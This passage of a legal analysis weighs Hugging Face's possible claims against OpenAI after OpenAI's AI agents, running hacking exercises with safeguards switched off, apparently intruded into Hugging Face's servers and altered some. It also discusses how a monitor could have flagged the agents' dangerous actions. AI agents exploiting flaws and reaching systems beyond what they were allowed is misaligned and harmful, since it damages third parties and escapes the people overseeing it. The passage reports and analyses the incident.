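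Of OpenAI's omissions, the lack of better monitoring may be the hardest to defend. OpenAI needed to switch off safeguards that would have blocked the hacking exercises, but a monitor can alert staff without blocking anything. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that Auto-review, the checker it offers to customers, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. The company would answer that it ran these experiments knowing what to look for. Even so, Auto-review had been available since April, so using it to monitor the tests was at least worth trying.

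### What Hugging Face could recover

OpenAI's strongest defence may be that negligence law usually does not cover purely financial loss. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses lost customers after a gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes. California's supreme court held that the gas company had no duty to protect those businesses from purely financial loss.

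Hugging Face is better placed than those businesses because the agents were inside its own systems, but it would need to show that the agents damaged those systems. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the same court held that a former employee who sent thousands of unwanted emails to Intel's staff had not committed trespass to Intel's computers, because the emails neither damaged the computers nor impaired their functioning. A court could apply similar reasoning to a negligence claim. Hugging Face would then be able to recover the cost of repairing altered servers, but it might not be able to recover the cost of checking untouched ones or its losses from customers who left out of worry.

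The computer crime law makes recovery easier on this point because it lets the owner of a system recover the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered it. But Hugging Face would then have to prove knowing access, whereas negligence requires only carelessness. A sensible lawyer would therefore plead both claims.

OpenAI could also ask the jury to reduce the damages by Hugging Face's share of the fault, because the agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's servers. Blaming the users who left their credentials exposed would help OpenAI less, because in California each wrongdoer can owe the plaintiff's whole economic loss, minus the plaintiff's own share.

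Punitive damages would be difficult to obtain. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a company is generally liable for them only if an officer, director or managing agent was involved. OpenAI's statement that its leaders did not appreciate the message board would therefore be useful against a claim for punitive damages, though it would be a poor defence to a claim for compensation.

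Hugging Face could use OpenAI's technical report as evidence, because courts generally admit a party's own statements against it. Hugging Face might have more trouble getting records of the investigation behind the report, because OpenAI says it retained outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. However, a similar arrangement did not keep Capital One's report confidential.
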